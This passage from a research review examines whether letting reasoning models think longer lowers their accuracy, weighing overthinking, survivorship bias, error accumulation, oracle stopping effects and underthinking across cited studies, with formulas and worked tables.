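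The best budget also depended on difficulty. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems (level 1) and 7,500 for the hardest (level 5). This fits the idea that models gain less from further thinking on easy questions.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues also counted how often an answer changed from right to wrong (lost) or from wrong to right (gained). They report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, lost answers outnumber gained ones, by more than seven to one at the largest budget. But these counts cannot be right as described. They say each count covers all changes between a given budget and the maximum, so it should shrink as the starting budget rises. Instead, the number of lost answers grows from 31 to 83. Losing so many answers and gaining so few would also have made accuracy collapse, but it barely moved.

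Their reading of individual traces is more informative. In 54 of the 80 cases where R1-32B lost a right answer, they judged that it had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the answer. In one combinatorics problem, it reached the correct answer of 220 after 4,000 tokens, then wrote that it might have counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198. In 16 other cases, it tried a different, valid method and made a mistake applying it. In the remaining 10, the text had become repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason. The word "Wait" may itself prompt a model to reconsider a correct answer, so some of these reversals might not happen if the model were allowed to stop.

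Caldarella and colleagues let the models choose their own length and looked for the first correct prefix, the shortest beginning of a trace from which a forced answer is correct. In the earlier notation, where $z_i = 1$ marks a correct forced answer, this prefix ends at line

$$\tau = \min\{\, i : z_i = 1 \,\}$$

where $i = 0$ means that the model answers without any trace. In the invented trace about digit sums, $\tau$ is 2. The harmful-overthinking rate is the share of all questions on which harmful overthinking occurs.

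The researchers then worked out how accurate each model would be if it always stopped at $\tau$. On image tests, accuracy rose by nearly 10% on average and, according to their summary, by up to 21%. Their detailed results include a slightly larger gain of 23.3 points for R1-VL on the visual mathematics benchmark MathVision. Gains were also large on text-only tests. On GPQA, Alibaba's Qwen3 would have scored 77.9% instead of 55.8%, and on the much smaller AIME 2025 it would have scored 91.7% instead of 58.3%.

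These gains equal the harmful-overthinking rate, because stopping at $\tau$ corrects exactly the questions that the model had right at some point but ended up getting wrong. On GPQA, adding the 22.1% rate to the original accuracy of 55.8% gives 77.9%. No real system could achieve this, because finding $\tau$ requires knowing the correct answer.

Caldarella and colleagues argue that these early answers are more than lucky guesses. The rate on multiple-choice questions was less than half the rate on free-form questions, whereas luck should produce the opposite pattern, because guessing works better when there are only a few options. The researchers suggest that a fixed list of options constrains the model's reasoning, while an open question gives it more room to drift.

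They also examined what went wrong in 4,842 of the harmful traces. They compared each finished trace with the last point at which its forced answer was correct, and another model, Qwen3.6-35B, classified the main error as visual, logical or a miscalculation. Miscalculation was never the most common type for any combination of model and benchmark, and often made up less than 10% of the errors. Visual errors reached 73.8% for one model on MathVision, and logical errors reached 70.9% for another on MathVerse, which also tests mathematics with diagrams.

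In two examples, a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one without any new evidence. In the first, it counted six missing bricks in a picture, then claimed to see two missing on the right and changed its answer to five. In the second, it answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation.

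One of their results counts against the simplest version of the view. If length were the main problem, shorter traces should lose fewer right answers. The researchers stopped each trace once its forced answer had stayed the same for five lines in a row. This roughly halved the average length, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the harmful-overthinking rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Models sometimes leave a right answer and later return to it, and stopping early can prevent them from returning.

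### Errors that accumulate

Even if a model never gets distracted, a longer chain of reasoning gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step has a 99.5% chance of being correct, the final answer depends on every step, and the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is then $0.995^n$, which is about 61% for 100 steps and 8% for 500.

The calculation looks devastating for traces that run to thousands of tokens, but reasoning models do repair mistakes. Let $e$ be the chance that a step breaks a correct line of reasoning, and $r$ the chance that a step repairs a broken one. If the trace starts out correct, the chance that it is correct after $n$ steps is

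$$q_n = \frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-r-e)^n$$

The table keeps $e$ at 0.5% and varies $r$.

| Chance of repair at each step | Correct after 100 steps | Correct after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 74% | 67% |
| 5% | 91% | 91% |

If the model sometimes repairs its errors, accuracy settles at $r/(r+e)$ instead of falling towards zero, where $r$ is the rate at which it repairs errors and $e$ is the rate at which it makes them. Accuracy rises to the same level if the trace starts out wrong. The length of the trace then matters much less than the ratio of $r$ to $e$.

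Further thinking can still do harm. In the bottom row, a model that is certain to be right at the start loses nine points by continuing to think. Further thinking lowers accuracy whenever the model's current chance of being right is above the level at which that chance settles. Zhou, Rong and Lin measured a small average loss of this kind when a model continued from correct answers.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, use error accumulation to explain why accuracy can rise with length at first and then fall, in the shape of an upside-down U. Their model describes a task with $T$ operations, such as additions, that a language model splits into $N$ steps. More steps mean fewer operations per step, so each step is easier. But at every step the language model also has to work out what to do next, and it may get that wrong. In the simplest case, the chance of a correct answer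 is

$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

Here $M$ stands for the language model's ability, $C$ is the hardest task its training prepared it for, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The fraction $T/C$ is the chance of choosing the wrong next step, and $T/(NM)$ is the chance of making a mistake in carrying it out. Accuracy is highest at

$$N^* = \frac{TZ}{M(Z+1)}, \qquad Z = W_{-1}\!\left(-\frac{1-T/C}{e}\right)$$

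In this formula, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $W_{-1}$ is the lower branch of the Lambert function, which solves $we^w = x$ for $w$.

To illustrate the curve with invented numbers, suppose a task has 10 operations, $M$ is 20, $C$ is 1,000 and $\alpha$ is 1.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 50% | 55% | 56% | 54% | 37% | 22% |

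Doing everything in one step is too hard. Splitting the task into four steps helps, but each step after that makes the work only slightly easier and adds another 1% chance of choosing the wrong thing to do. The formula also implies that the best number of steps is higher for harder tasks and lower for more capable models.

Wu and colleagues tested this on small GPT-2 models that they had trained to add up lists of numbers in steps of a chosen size. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. They also took a set of hard mathematics problems and sampled 60 solutions of varying length to each. The best length was 14 steps for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and 4 for the largest. The researchers picked the best length after seeing the results, so some of its advantage may be luck.

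The additions experiment is good evidence that splitting a task too finely can cause errors, but it doesn't test what happens when a reasoning model reaches an answer and then reconsiders it. The longer solutions in the experiment divide the same work into smaller pieces, and none of them goes back over a finished result. The formula has no separate term for checking or backtracking, which Wu and colleagues treat as other ways of dividing up a task.

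Other researchers have also found a best length for a chain of thought. *Critical Thinking* (2025) measured a length at which accuracy peaks across ten reasoning tasks and a wide range of models. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives one from a different theory, in which a chain of thought replaces one choice among many possible answers with a series of choices among fewer. In this theory, thinking either does harm or helps up to a certain depth, depending on how many options each choice has.

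### Whether steps become less reliable

In the calculations so far, a step late in the trace is as reliable as an early one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that reliability falls as the trace grows. They attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text when it writes the next token. As the text gets longer, attention spreads over more of it, and the model finds it harder to pick out the facts it needs. Their error rate at step $d$ is

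$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start, $\gamma$ controls how fast it rises, and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which attention remains useful. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. At a constant 2%, the model would complete 30 steps without an error about 55% of the time. With the rising rate, the figure is 34%.

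If this is right, self-correction offers less protection. Accuracy settles at $r/(r+e)$, which falls as $e$ rises, so a model that repairs mistakes at a steady rate $r$ would still become less accurate as the trace grew longer.

The main test was a puzzle in which a model has to put a list in order by swapping neighbouring items. Guo, Wu and Yiu measured difficulty by the smallest number of swaps that solves the puzzle. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. Across 12 models, accuracy dropped below 50% between 19 and 31 swaps. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on solutions of the ideal length raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points on the longer puzzles. The researchers think this suggests the limit is in the architecture, though they tried fine-tuning on only one model. When the models could call a program that solves the puzzle exactly, they succeeded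 76% to 94% of the time on the longer puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% on their own.

These results show that models lose track of long sequences, but not that thinking longer makes this worse. A puzzle that needs 30 swaps is harder than one that needs 10, so difficulty and length rise together. Encouraging the models to reason for longer on the same puzzles raised accuracy slightly, by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

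The evidence for the role of attention is also indirect. Attention became more spread out as the traces grew, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 11% of the rise in errors. They attribute the rest to reduced attention to the most important earlier text, but they did not measure this.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the counting, grades or zebra experiments on a model released in 2026. The newest models Gema and colleagues tested date from mid-2025. The 2026 papers by Zhou, Ling and colleagues and by Caldarella and colleagues used older models. The newest model in Guo, Wu and Yiu's study was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

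Other tests on recent models show diminishing returns from more reasoning, and sometimes a small dip in scores at the highest settings. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) studied words such as "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on context. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse at max effort than at high, but its scores across all settings differed by at most 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at extra-high effort. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting world events, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as effort rose to high, but did not improve further at extra-high.

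Much larger budgets still help when models can use tools or submit several answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to April 2026 with budgets of millions of tokens, and scores in research mathematics, expert questions and cybersecurity kept rising well beyond the usual limits. However, in one of the two conditions, the researchers told the model whether each submission was correct and ended the run at the first correct one, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. They also limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call, because earlier results on Humanity's Last Exam had suggested that accuracy peaks there. The results show that extra computation helps when a model can use it for new attempts, but the study did not test what happens when a model keeps reconsidering a single answer.

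## The case that hard problems cause both the long deliberation and the errors

According to the second explanation, long traces come mostly from hard problems, so they can end in more errors even if every extra line helps a little. Similarly, people who stay in hospital longest are more likely to die there, mainly because they were sicker when they arrived. If this explanation is right, cutting long traces short would usually lower their accuracy, and the apparent harm from long deliberation should shrink when researchers compare stopping with continuing from the same point.

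### Why slow decisions can be less accurate without being too slow

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, proved that slower decisions can be less accurate even when a person always stops at the best moment. They used a drift-diffusion model, the kind of model that Sunde and colleagues used to interpret slow mistakes in chess. A person has to choose between two options, left and right, and gathers noisy evidence about which is better. At time $t$ the balance of evidence is

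$$Z_t = \delta t + \alpha\sqrt{2}\,B_t$$

The drift $\delta$ is the average rate at which evidence builds up. It is positive if the left option is better, negative if the right one is, and close to zero if the problem is hard. $B_t$ is random noise that wanders up and down with no overall direction, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The person decides as soon as the evidence in either direction reaches a threshold $b(t)$:

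$$\tau = \min\{\,t : |Z_t| \ge b(t)\,\}$$

If the left option is better, the odds that a decision at time $t$ is right are $e^{\delta b(t)/\alpha^2}$ to 1. Time affects these odds only through the threshold $b(t)$. With a constant threshold, quick and slow decisions on the same problem are equally accurate. If the threshold falls over time, slow decisions are less accurate because the person settles for weaker evidence.

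Differences between problems have a similar effect even when the threshold is constant. The numbers below are invented, with $\alpha = 1$ and time in seconds.

| Problem | Drift | Threshold | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 99.8% |
| Hard | 0.2 | 3 | 4.4 | 65% |
| Hard, with a lower threshold | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 57% |

In the first two rows, the slower decisions are much less accurate. But the third row shows that deciding faster would reduce accuracy on the hard problem.

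Usually a person doesn't know in advance how hard a problem is, and thinking takes time and effort. If the evidence is still near zero after a long time, the two options are probably about equally good, and it is hardly worth thinking further. The best threshold for how much evidence to require before deciding therefore shrinks towards zero in the long run. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that with this threshold, accuracy averaged over many problems never rises with decision time, as long as the person has correct expectations about the mix of problems. Two selection effects outweigh the benefit of the extra evidence that comes with time. Quick decisions tend to be the ones where the evidence happened to be strong, and they tend to be about easy problems.

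Accuracy can rise with thinking time when somebody else fixes that time in advance, even if it falls with the time people choose to take. On the hard problem in the table, a person who had to answer after exactly one second would be right 56% of the time, compared with 76% after 25 seconds.

The drift-diffusion model proves that slow mistakes can occur even when thinking does no harm. It can't rule out such harm in a reasoning model, because it assumes that evidence points the right way on average, however long a person gathers it. A reasoning model uses text it has already written as evidence, so a mistake in that text can lead to later errors.

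### A falling curve in which no trace gets worse

The survivorship effect in curves of accuracy against thinking budget is the same kind of selection. Zhou and colleagues, in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give an exact way to separate it from real changes in the answers. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the forced answer at budget $T$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $\tau$ be the length at which a trace ends. The usual curve shows $M(T)$, the accuracy among traces that are still running at $T$. Between $T$ and a later budget $T'$, it changes by

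$$M(T')-M(T) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T')-A(T)\mid \tau\ge T']}_{\text{change within traces}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T)\mid \tau\ge T']-\mathbb{E}[A(T)\mid \tau\ge T]}_{\text{change in which traces remain}}$$

The change within traces is the difference between the earlier and later answers of the traces that reach the later budget. The change in which traces remain is the difference between those traces and the whole group at the earlier budget, before any of their answers have changed.

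Suppose 100 traces are still running at 2,000 tokens. Sixty are about to finish, and 57 of those have the right answer (95%). Of the other 40, 12 have it (30%), so accuracy across all 100 is 69%. By 4,000 tokens the sixty have finished, and six more of the remaining 40 have reached the right answer, which raises that group's accuracy to 45%. Accuracy among traces still running has therefore dropped from 69% to 45%. Improvement within the remaining traces added 15 points, while the exit of the sixty subtracted 39, the difference between 69% and 30%. No trace lost a right answer, and accuracy over all 100 rose from 69% to 75%.

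Zhou and colleagues applied this to six models on MATH-500. The table shows the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy among running traces | Change within traces | Change in which traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 1.5B version | -8.3 | +8.5 | -16.8 |
| R1, 7B version | -4.4 | +20.0 | -24.4 |
| R1, 8B version | -9.3 | +16.6 | -25.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | -2.6 | +7.6 | -10.2 |
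| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 3.8B | -7.5 | +9.1 | -16.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | -1.7 |

In all six models, the traces that kept running improved on average. For Qwen3.5-2B, the only one released in 2026, few correct traces dropped out and the curve rose. The curve fell for the other five, entirely because of which traces remained. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, the 1.5B model's traces also improved, by 7.3 points, while the curve fell by 4.4.

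With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the 1.5B model's curve fell by 28.6 points after 4,096 tokens. The change within traces was +7.9 points, with a 95% interval from -4.4 to +21.8, so a modest loss within traces is still possible at these lengths.

Longer deliberation can also improve accuracy on average while making some answers worse. If a model reaches the right answer in ten traces and abandons it in three others, accuracy rises overall, but stopping those three earlier would still have helped.

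### How often a right answer is lost

Zhou and colleagues measured losses directly at the 379 points described earlier. They had the 1.5B model continue four times from each point, and its accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. Each was the first point in its trace, within the first 2,048 tokens, where the model answered correctly when forced to answer. They chose the points without looking at how the original traces ended, because studying only the traces that ended wrong would exaggerate the harm.

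The average loss has a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.2 points. Difficulty cannot explain this loss, because stopping and continuing start from the same question and text. The loss is therefore evidence that further thinking causes a small but real harm.

The harm is also concentrated at a few points. At 13 of the 379 points, the model lost the answer in at least two of the four continuations. Twelve of the 379 points came from original traces that ended in a wrong answer. New continuations from those 12 points ended correctly 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from all the others. Seven of the 12 problems were at the hardest of the benchmark's five levels, but two were at level 2.

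A larger sample showed the same concentration. The researchers ran the model eight times on each of 367 problems, and in 100 of the 2,936 traces, or 3.4%, it had a right answer early and ended with a wrong one. The ten most affected problems accounted for 40% of these traces. On five problems, the model went from right to wrong in at least five of the eight runs, which should almost never happen if every problem carried the same risk.

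Some of these losses may be reconsiderations that the token limit cut off. In an earlier test from the 12 points, 85 of 96 continuations reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing, and the researchers had to force an answer. But a higher limit did not seem to solve the problem. When the researchers let a fresh set of traces run to 16,384 tokens, 3.3% lost an early right answer, compared with 2.5% of the same traces cut off at 4,096.

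### Why final accuracy alone cannot decide when to stop

Developers often train a second model, or a small classifier on the first model's internal activity, to predict whether a trace will end correctly. Zhou and colleagues show that stopping a trace when this prediction starts to fall would not work, even if the prediction were perfect.

Let $f_t$ be final accuracy at step $t$. An exact forecast already takes account of everything the model might do next, including any right answers it might throw away. On average, then, the next forecast equals the current one:

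$$\mathbb{E}[f_{t+1}\mid \text{trace up to } t] = f_t$$

Mathematicians call such a forecast a martingale. It can still jump when something unexpected happens, but nobody can predict in which direction. This holds whether further thinking helps or hurts.

Suppose a model would certainly answer correctly if it stopped now, but has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong answer if it continues. If it continues, its expected final accuracy is 90%, and that forecast doesn't change until the model either abandons the correct answer or finishes with it. Stopping now would raise expected accuracy by ten percentage points, even though a steady forecast of 90% looks reassuring.

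The missing quantity is stop-now accuracy, $s_t$. At the end of the trace, the current answer is the final answer, so the two accuracies meet. The gap between them before then must equal the change in stop-now accuracy that is still to come, with the sign reversed:

$$s_t - f_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}(s_{k+1}-s_k)\,\Big|\,\text{trace up to } t\Big]$$

The gap is positive if further thinking will on balance make the current answer worse, in which case the model should stop, and negative if further thinking will on balance improve it. A penalty for each extra token favors stopping, so it can make sense to stop even when continuing would slightly raise accuracy.

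Looking only at the current answer can be just as misleading. At 90 of the points where the 1.5B model was right, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false hint into its trace. The hint was worded as the model's own reasoning and presented a wrong answer as the correction of an error. At 60 points, the wrong answer was one the model had often given to that problem in other runs. At the other 30, it was the right answer plus one.

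| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Forced answer just after the hint | 32.2% |
| Final answer after the hint | 93.6% |
| Final answer without the hint | 94.4% |

When forced to answer right after the hint, the model repeated the false answer in 64.4% of cases. This may only show that the model copies the last answer it read when it has to answer immediately. Given more time, it nearly always recovered, ending with the false answer in only 5.0% of cases. Stopping right after the hint would have been the worst decision, even though the forecast of the final answer had barely changed.

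The researchers also tried a vaguer interruption, telling the model only that an earlier step contained a mistake and that it should redo the solution. The model's final answer was then correct 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.8% without the interruption. At least in this small model, a single expression of doubt was not enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Lucky guesses and hindsight

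Caldarella and colleagues reported that stopping at the first correct prefix would raise accuracy by up to 21%. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar calculation, using an oracle that knows the right answer to stop each trace at its earliest correct checkpoint. Accuracy rose by only 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 points for the 7B model. These gains are uncertain because each reflects just two rescued traces, out of 110 and 80 respectively, but they are still much smaller than 21%.

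Luck can produce a big gain for an oracle even when thinking does no harm at all. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of giving the right answer whenever it has to answer, and that each answer is independent of the others. Its final accuracy is 30%, and it would be 30% wherever the model stopped. But an oracle that may choose among five stopping points fails only if all five answers are wrong:

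$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

The oracle gains 53 percentage points by picking out lucky guesses. In 53% of the traces, the model answers correctly at one of the first four stopping points and incorrectly at the end, which counts as harmful overthinking under the earlier definition. Adding stopping points inflates the apparent harm further because it gives the model more chances to guess correctly.

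| Stopping points | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's score | 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |

Real forced answers are not independent, because neighbouring ones follow almost the same text. If all five were always identical, the oracle would score 30% and gain nothing. Actual traces fall between these two extremes, but some studies use very many stopping points. Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer after every line, and Qwen3's traces on AIME 2025 averaged 372.5 lines. *ThinkBrake* (2025) allowed its oracle to stop at the end of any sentence, which corrected 61% of the failures on AIME problems.

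Zhou and colleagues checked 240 traces for right answers that were later lost. They found five when they checked every 1,024 tokens, five at every 512, and seven at every 256. In the two extra cases, the trace held a right answer only briefly, between the wider checkpoints. Frequent checking can inflate the harm by counting such brief answers, but some of them may be real discoveries, and sparse checking would miss their loss.

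Caldarella and colleagues answer the lucky-guess objection by pointing out that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, where guessing is easier. They also repeated the measurement on one model with different random seeds, and the same questions tended to need little reasoning each time.

This is good evidence against blind guessing between options, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of luck. A model that wavers between two plausible answers to a free-form question can hit the right one by chance at any line. The rate of apparent harm from luck also depends on difficulty. With five independent answers per trace, apparent harm occurs in 20% of traces if each answer has an 80% chance of being right, and in 47% if each has a 50% chance. If the free-form questions were harder for these models, luck alone could produce the higher rate. It could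 also produce the agreement between seeds, since an easy question offers a good chance of an early right answer on every run.

Another of their results has the same ambiguity. After a model first reached a right answer, the probability that it was still right fell quickly and levelled off at around 20% after about 100 more lines. But across their image tests, roughly 87% of the traces that ever reached a right answer ended with one. The 20% figure probably applies only to the minority of traces that ran that long, which would be another survivorship effect.

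Repeated sampling is a better test of luck. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut traces from six open models into steps of about 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at every cut. This let them estimate how accurate the model would be if it stopped there, without relying on a single answer. They then measured how far accuracy fell from its highest point in each trace to the end.

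| Benchmark | Share of tokens after the best point | Loss by the end, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| AIME 2024 to 2026 | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 61.4% | 17.0 |

On MATH-500, the loss is close to the small gains Zhou and colleagues found for their oracle. Most of the tokens come after the best point, but they do little damage. The losses in science and programming are much larger. These results give the free-form reply mixed support. The biggest loss is on the multiple-choice benchmark, where it could reflect lucky guesses, but a lucky guess can hardly explain a working program.

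Sixteen draws reduce the influence of luck but don't remove it. Suppose a trace has a constant 60% chance of a right answer at each of 20 points. With 16 draws at each, the best-looking point would still score about 82% on average, so the trace would seem to have lost 22 points. An unsure model on GPQA is in roughly this situation, since average accuracy there was 63%. Guan and colleagues found an average loss over all benchmarks of 9.0 points with all 16 draws, 9.3 with 12, 9.9 with eight and 11.1 with four. These four values closely fit a curve that levels off at about 7 points for an unlimited number of draws, though that is an extrapolation.

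Even with perfect measurement, choosing stopping points in hindsight can make further thinking look harmful when it has no effect on average accuracy. Suppose a model's stop-now accuracy midway through a trace is 50%, and further thinking is equally likely to raise it to 100% or lower it to zero. In hindsight, it is best to stop at the end of the traces that improve and in the middle of those that get worse, for an average accuracy of 75%. Final accuracy is 50%, so thinking appears to lower accuracy by 25 points. But nobody could have told the two kinds of trace apart in the middle, and stopping them all there would also have scored 50%.

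Guan and colleagues' results provide a partial check on both problems. Full thinking scored 72.3%, while an oracle that chose the best stopping point in each trace reached about 81%. When the oracle had to choose one token limit for all 16 traces of a question, it reached only about 76%, so more than half of the gain disappeared. Luck affects this second score much less because each choice averages 256 answers. Some of the lost gain may be real harm that a shared limit misses because it happens at different points in different traces.

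The same caution applies to *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which found that further reasoning could make a correct answer wrong in up to 20.59% of cases. Sometimes correctness changed even though the candidate answer written in the trace stayed the same, which suggests that part of the instability comes from how forced answers are extracted from the trace.

### Confused runs and assigned budgets

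A broader version of the second explanation also covers cases where a longer attempt at a question does worse than a shorter attempt at the same question. Something may go wrong in a particular run that causes both the extra length and the error.

Suppose a model misreads a number in the third line of its reasoning. Its later results are inconsistent, so it tries three methods, checks each one and gives a wrong answer after 9,000 tokens. On another run it reads the number correctly and finishes in 2,000. The misreading caused both the extra length and the error, and the long run never reached the right answer, but comparing the runs by length alone suggests that the extra 7,000 tokens caused the error. In the drift-diffusion model, slow decisions on a single problem are also less accurate when the threshold, the amount of evidence needed to decide, falls over time.

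Measurements suggest that runs of the same problem differ a great deal. Zhou and colleagues estimated that differences between problems account for only about a quarter of the variation in whether a run loses an early right answer, so most of the variation comes from differences between runs of the same problem. Guan and colleagues compared pairs of traces from the same model on the same question and found that the measured loss differed by 10 points on average.

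The benchmark's difficulty levels also explain little of the drop in accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the 1.5B model's traces by length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every extra 512 tokens. It still fell by 8.4 points when they compared only problems of the same level. Removing the traces that had hit the token limit reduced the drop to 2.4 points. The longest group consisted largely of traces that had reached the limit before settling on an answer, whatever had made them long.

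Confusion might also grow as a trace gets longer, in which case length would be part of the cause. The explanations differ on whether stopping earlier would have prevented the error. Comparing traces by the lengths they reached on their own cannot settle this, because difficulty and confusion help determine those lengths.

Assigning token budgets at random avoids this confounding. Suppose researchers randomly give the model either 2,000 or 8,000 tokens before each run. The budget then can't depend on how hard the question is or on mistakes the model makes later, so with enough runs both groups contain about the same mix of hard questions and confused runs. If the 8,000-token group does worse, the larger budget caused it. Running every question at every budget achieves the same balance.

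The comparison works only if researchers count every run, including those that finish before using their full budget. If they drop the early finishers, survivorship bias returns.

In the counting tests by Gema and colleagues, a steep fall in R1's accuracy appeared only when they sorted its traces by length. Claude Opus 4's accuracy, however, fell as its assigned reasoning budget grew, so neither hard questions nor runs in which the model got confused can explain that decline.

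Assigning a budget by telling a model to think harder or adding "Wait" may change how the model thinks as well as how long. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by branching from 379 fixed points and letting the model continue as it normally would.

### How far the evidence reaches

Zhou and colleagues studied only mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and models with at most 8 billion parameters. They tested budgets above 4,096 tokens, up to 16,384, on only one 1.5B model. Guan and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and allowed up to 32,768 tokens for thinking. The much greater losses they found in science and programming are a reason not to assume that harm is rare outside mathematics, even if luck and hindsight inflate the figures.

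Very hard problems are also difficult to study in small models. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model found an early right answer in only 12 of 120 traces, and it lost none of those answers. With only 12 cases, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 25%. A stronger model would find more right answers and have more chances to lose them. But the developers of the strongest models usually hide the full trace, which outside researchers would need to cut it and restart it from a chosen point.

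## The case that the search is badly steered and its results are not used

The third explanation is that models search badly and fail to use their results. On this view, what a model does in a trace matters much more than the trace's length. For example, a model might follow a sound method to the end and check the result, or it might spend an equally long trace on the same question starting several methods and finishing none. If this explanation is right, changing what a trace contains should change its accuracy even when its length stays about the same.

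### Promising lines that models abandon

Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced the term underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025). They mainly studied R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview on hard mathematics and science questions. To count changes of approach, they collected phrases such as "alternatively" from QwQ's responses. They then used another model, Llama-3.3-70B, to find such phrases in each response and identify which ones marked a real change. They counted the text between two changes as one thought.

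On AIME 2024, wrong answers had on average 3.25 times as many tokens as right ones and 5.18 times as many switches, or roughly 60% more switches per token. This doesn't show that switching causes errors, because the models also switched more on harder problems. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found more switching on harder problems, and points out that switching is useful when an approach has really failed.

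A model may also switch thoughts because it has not found a workable approach. To distinguish this from underthinking, Wang and colleagues gave two smaller versions of R1 the problem, the correct answer and one thought at a time, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that could. In one example, QwQ began by correctly recognising two equations as ellipses, which was workable, but then went through 24 more thoughts and ended with an unsupported guess.

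They turned this into an underthinking score, the average share of a wrong response that comes after its first promising thought:

$$\xi = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{u_i}{n_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of wrong responses, $n_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $u_i$ is the length up to the end of the first promising thought. If there is no promising thought, $u_i$ equals $n_i$ and the response scores zero. The ellipse response had 7,681 tokens and its first thought ended at token 411, so it scores about 0.95.

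The 70% figure is probably too high. The judges labeled 18.2% of 55 thoughts known to be wrong as promising. If these errors were independent, the judges would have an 87% chance of labeling at least one thought promising in a response with ten thoughts that were all wrong.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the switching directly. During the first 600 tokens of each thought, they subtracted 3 from the model's scores for words such as "alternatively", which divides the odds of writing such a word by about 20. They chose these settings using earlier AIME problems.

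| Model and test | Switching words per response | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ, hardest MATH-500 problems | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1 → 83.7 |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6 → 59.1 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3 → 44.1 |
| R1, 32B version, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4 → 64.1 |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8 → 74.8 |

Accuracy rose in all five comparisons, which is some evidence that switching does harm. But larger reductions in switching didn't reliably bring larger gains. The largest gain came with the smallest reduction, and QwQ gained only 1.5 points on GPQA when its use of switching words fell by two thirds. Simply telling R1 to complete every idea hardly changed how often it switched, and its accuracy fell slightly to 72.4%.

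### Whether changing approach helps

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, asked whether changing approach partway through a trace improves the answer. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles to free a trapped car. They counted a change of strategy only if GPT-4o judged it to be real and the text also had a cue such as "wait".

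By this strict definition, only 6.31% of traces contained a shift. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, traces with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for traces without one. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because more than 80% of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved anyway.

The mathematics results are more informative. Traces with a shift were about 18 percentage points less accurate than traces without one, but the gap narrowed to about 8 points when comparing traces on the same problem. More than half of the apparent harm therefore came from differences between problems. In crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate, but after controlling for the clue, this advantage could be due to chance.

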